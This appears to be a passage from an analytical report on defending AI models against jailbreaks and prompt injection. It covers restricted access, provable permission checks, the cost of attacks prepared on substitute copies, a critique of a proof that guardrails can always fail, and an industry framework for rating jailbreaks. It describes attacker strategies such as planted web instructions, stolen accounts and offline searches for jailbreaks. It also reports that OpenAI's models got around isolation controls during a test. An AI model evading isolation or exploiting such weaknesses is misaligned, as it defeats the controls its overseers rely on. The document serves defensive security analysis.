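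Anthropic therefore expects to block these uses of Claude Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. OpenAI decided to limit the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The industry's safety frameworks allow for such steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk and calls for extra safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to enable serious harm.

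Restricted access can also ease the shared limit on false refusals. If the bakery gives its bakers a separate login through which the assistant will discuss how much acid a sponge can take, the assistant can refuse that question from everyone else without stopping the bakers' work. Similarly, a developer with a separate route for security professionals can set stricter thresholds for the public.

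Without that route, stricter safeguards affect every user. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers block many harmless requests as a result.

Restricting a dangerous function to approved users is only as effective as the separation between their access and the public's. If the public uses the same model behind stricter layers, a jailbreak can still bring out the function. The protection is stronger if the public model lacks the ability. Attackers also have a reason to steal approved users' accounts, since one account may give them access that would otherwise take a long search for a jailbreak.

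Restricting access to models can also leave defenders without useful tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders an advantage that may not last, and that they should receive advanced models while they still have it. That is a reason to give many defenders access, but each added account is another one that attackers could steal.

### Permission checks that no wording can change

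A developer can put a check, written in ordinary program code, between an AI agent and the software tools it uses. The result of the check does not depend on how persuasive the text is.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that gives each input a level of trust based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and material from the web. When the system combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest of their levels. A separate program allows an action only if the inputs controlling it are trusted enough.

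Suppose the bakery's agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to refund every customer. The bakery requires the operator's authority for refunds, and this instruction came from the web, so the program will block the refund even if the instruction fools the model. Rewording the page any number of times won't help the attacker, because the program's decision doesn't depend on the wording.

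There are only a few trust levels, so Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't authorize an action or change which operation the system performs. The proof doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so it would hold even if the model's supplier had trained it to evade the defense.

His system also tries to stop planted instructions from affecting what the model writes, but he could only measure how well this works, not prove it. On a test set not used in development, these defenses raised the share of attacks resisted from 27 to 94 percent, while the quality of ordinary answers fell by about 4 percent. When attackers adapted, the system resisted 87 percent of attacks. The proved limit on actions held throughout.

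The proof assumes that the system labels each input's origin correctly and that the permission checker and the software carrying out actions work as intended. Real controls can fail at such points. OpenAI reports that during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around isolation controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov designed and tested his system himself, so independent tests would be valuable.

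A permission check doesn't stop an AI from giving out harmful information. If a user asks for the lemon cake recipe, the answer itself is the harm, and no action needs approval. The check also can't help if the attacker already has the necessary permission, for example if the bakery lets customers order their own refunds. Developers can reduce that danger by giving agents fewer powers. Kumari, in *Explained*, relays similar advice that companies should limit what agents may do and require a person's approval for sensitive tasks.

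### Searching on a substitute

The main objection to charging for each try is that an attacker can make most of the tries on a private copy without risking a ban. In the test by McKenzie and colleagues, an attack prepared this way succeeded on 33 percent of requests after 40 tries per request on the real system. At 51 cents a try, 40 tries cost $20.40. If each try has a 1 percent chance of being detected, the attacker completes all 40 undetected about two-thirds of the time.

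Detection alone can therefore add very little to the cost of an attack. In the earlier example of a private copy, one in ten finished inputs also beat the real system, so the attack took 30,000 private tries and ten real ones. At one cent for each private try and $0.51 for each real one, the attack costs $300 + 10 × $0.51 = $305.10, compared with $300.10 without detection.

Detection matters more when the attacker's copy of the real system is poor, because the attacker has to risk an account more often. If only one in 10,000 finished inputs works on the real system, the attacker needs 30 million private tries, which cost $300,000, and 10,000 real ones, which cost $5,100. If AI then makes computing 100 times cheaper, the private tries cost $3,000, but the real ones still cost about $5,000 because the attacker keeps losing accounts. Private classifiers and account bans therefore strengthen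 each other, since a private classifier is harder to copy well.

The attacker also has to return to the real system to use the jailbreak, so account monitoring can still catch someone who needs many answers, even if the jailbreak took little effort to find.

| Measure | Effect on an attack prepared on a substitute |
|---|---|
| Hidden stage feedback | Little, because the substitute shows which layer failed |
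| Private classifiers | Strong if the substitute makes different mistakes, weak if it shares them |
| Random choice between classifiers | A few more real tries, or more accounts if the choice stays fixed for each account |
| Detection of the search | Almost none during preparation |
| Account bans and identity checks | Still apply to every real try and every use of the jailbreak |
| Fast patching | Can ruin a finished attack, but only after the developer learns of it or happens to change the system |
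| Restricted access | Unchanged for functions that the public system lacks |
| Fixed permission checks | Unchanged, because no wording gives an attacker permission |

These judgments are inferred from how each measure works. Only the attack on the real pipeline was tested in an experiment, and the researchers faced no bans or identity checks.

### Vassilev's argument that guardrails can always fail

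Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that developers can't avoid these costs by building a set of guardrails that no prompt can pass, because no such set is possible. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. It builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

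In his proof, Vassilev treats prompts as strings of text and the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer.
2. Pick a large number *n*. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompts, it must therefore be true that no program this short outputs them.
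3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for one of those prompts. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program would be very short. Most of it stays the same whatever *n* is, and writing down *n* itself takes few bits. If *n* is a million, it takes 20. The program would therefore output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

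The checker can therefore never verify the fact, although it is true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

Vassilev's conclusion goes further than the proof. The proof describes a fact that the checker can't verify, but that fact is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof. A guardrail that refuses everything is finite, yet no prompt gets past it, so a proof of the conclusion would have to assume at least that the system answers some useful requests.

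He gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. He assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts, and that programs exist to output every string up to the limit. The proof has another gap in one of its two cases, where the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, but the theorem requires it to be true.

His practical claim is still plausible. He points out that language is ambiguous and that attackers have practically unlimited ways to hide harmful intent in it. The UK AI Security Institute has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A developer who wants to offer a useful product should probably assume that some prompt will get through.

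Even if such a prompt exists, an attacker has to find it. Suppose one try in 100,000 succeeds and the attacker has $1,000. At one cent a try, the attacker can afford 100,000 tries and has a 63 percent chance of success. At 51 cents a try, the attacker can afford about 1,960 tries, and the chance falls to 2 percent even though the weakness is the same.

Vassilev allows for this kind of defense, noting that his proof doesn't show how to build an attack and that prompts that beat an old policy may fail against an updated one. In a NIST statement, he describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources." He recommends a constant search for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Those preparations matter because some attackers have far more resources than others. A government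 with a million dollars could afford nearly two million tries at 51 cents each and would almost certainly succeed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework

Developers who aim to raise the cost of an attack need a common way to report that cost. In November 2026 the Forum released a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

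Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three. Two rate how serious it is, based on how much it adds to what attackers can already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two rate how likely people are to find it and use it.

| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money for computing, privileged access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |
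| Ease of deployment | Someone with considerable expertise has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The gain in capability counts most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools doesn't rate highly, however easy it is to find. A jailbreak's score can also fall as other models improve, because the gain is measured against existing tools.

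Ease of discovery comes closest to measuring the effort needed for a first success, and ease of deployment the effort needed to use the jailbreak afterward. The Forum is right to separate them, since a novice may need only minutes to use a jailbreak that took specialists months to find.

But the framework rates a finished jailbreak, not the stack it beat. In the descriptions by Tom's Hardware and Kumari, none of the four scores records which layers were running, whether the attacker could tell them apart, how many tries the search took or how many accounts it used up. Suppose specialists spend $20,000 breaking a stack with one classifier and $2 million breaking a stack with five. Both jailbreaks could score zero for ease of discovery, even though one cost a hundred times as much to find. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak that was expensive to find, its ease-of-discovery score jumps to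 three, even though the stack hasn't changed.

The draft scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026 is similar, but it lets assessors rate a jailbreak higher if it combines with other known weaknesses to create a much greater risk. That would cover two partial solutions that each beat a different layer. Neither account of the Forum's framework mentions such a rule. Even with one, the rating would measure how dangerous the combination is, not what it took to find. To measure that, testers would have to report the tries, money and accounts they used, and which layers were active during the search.
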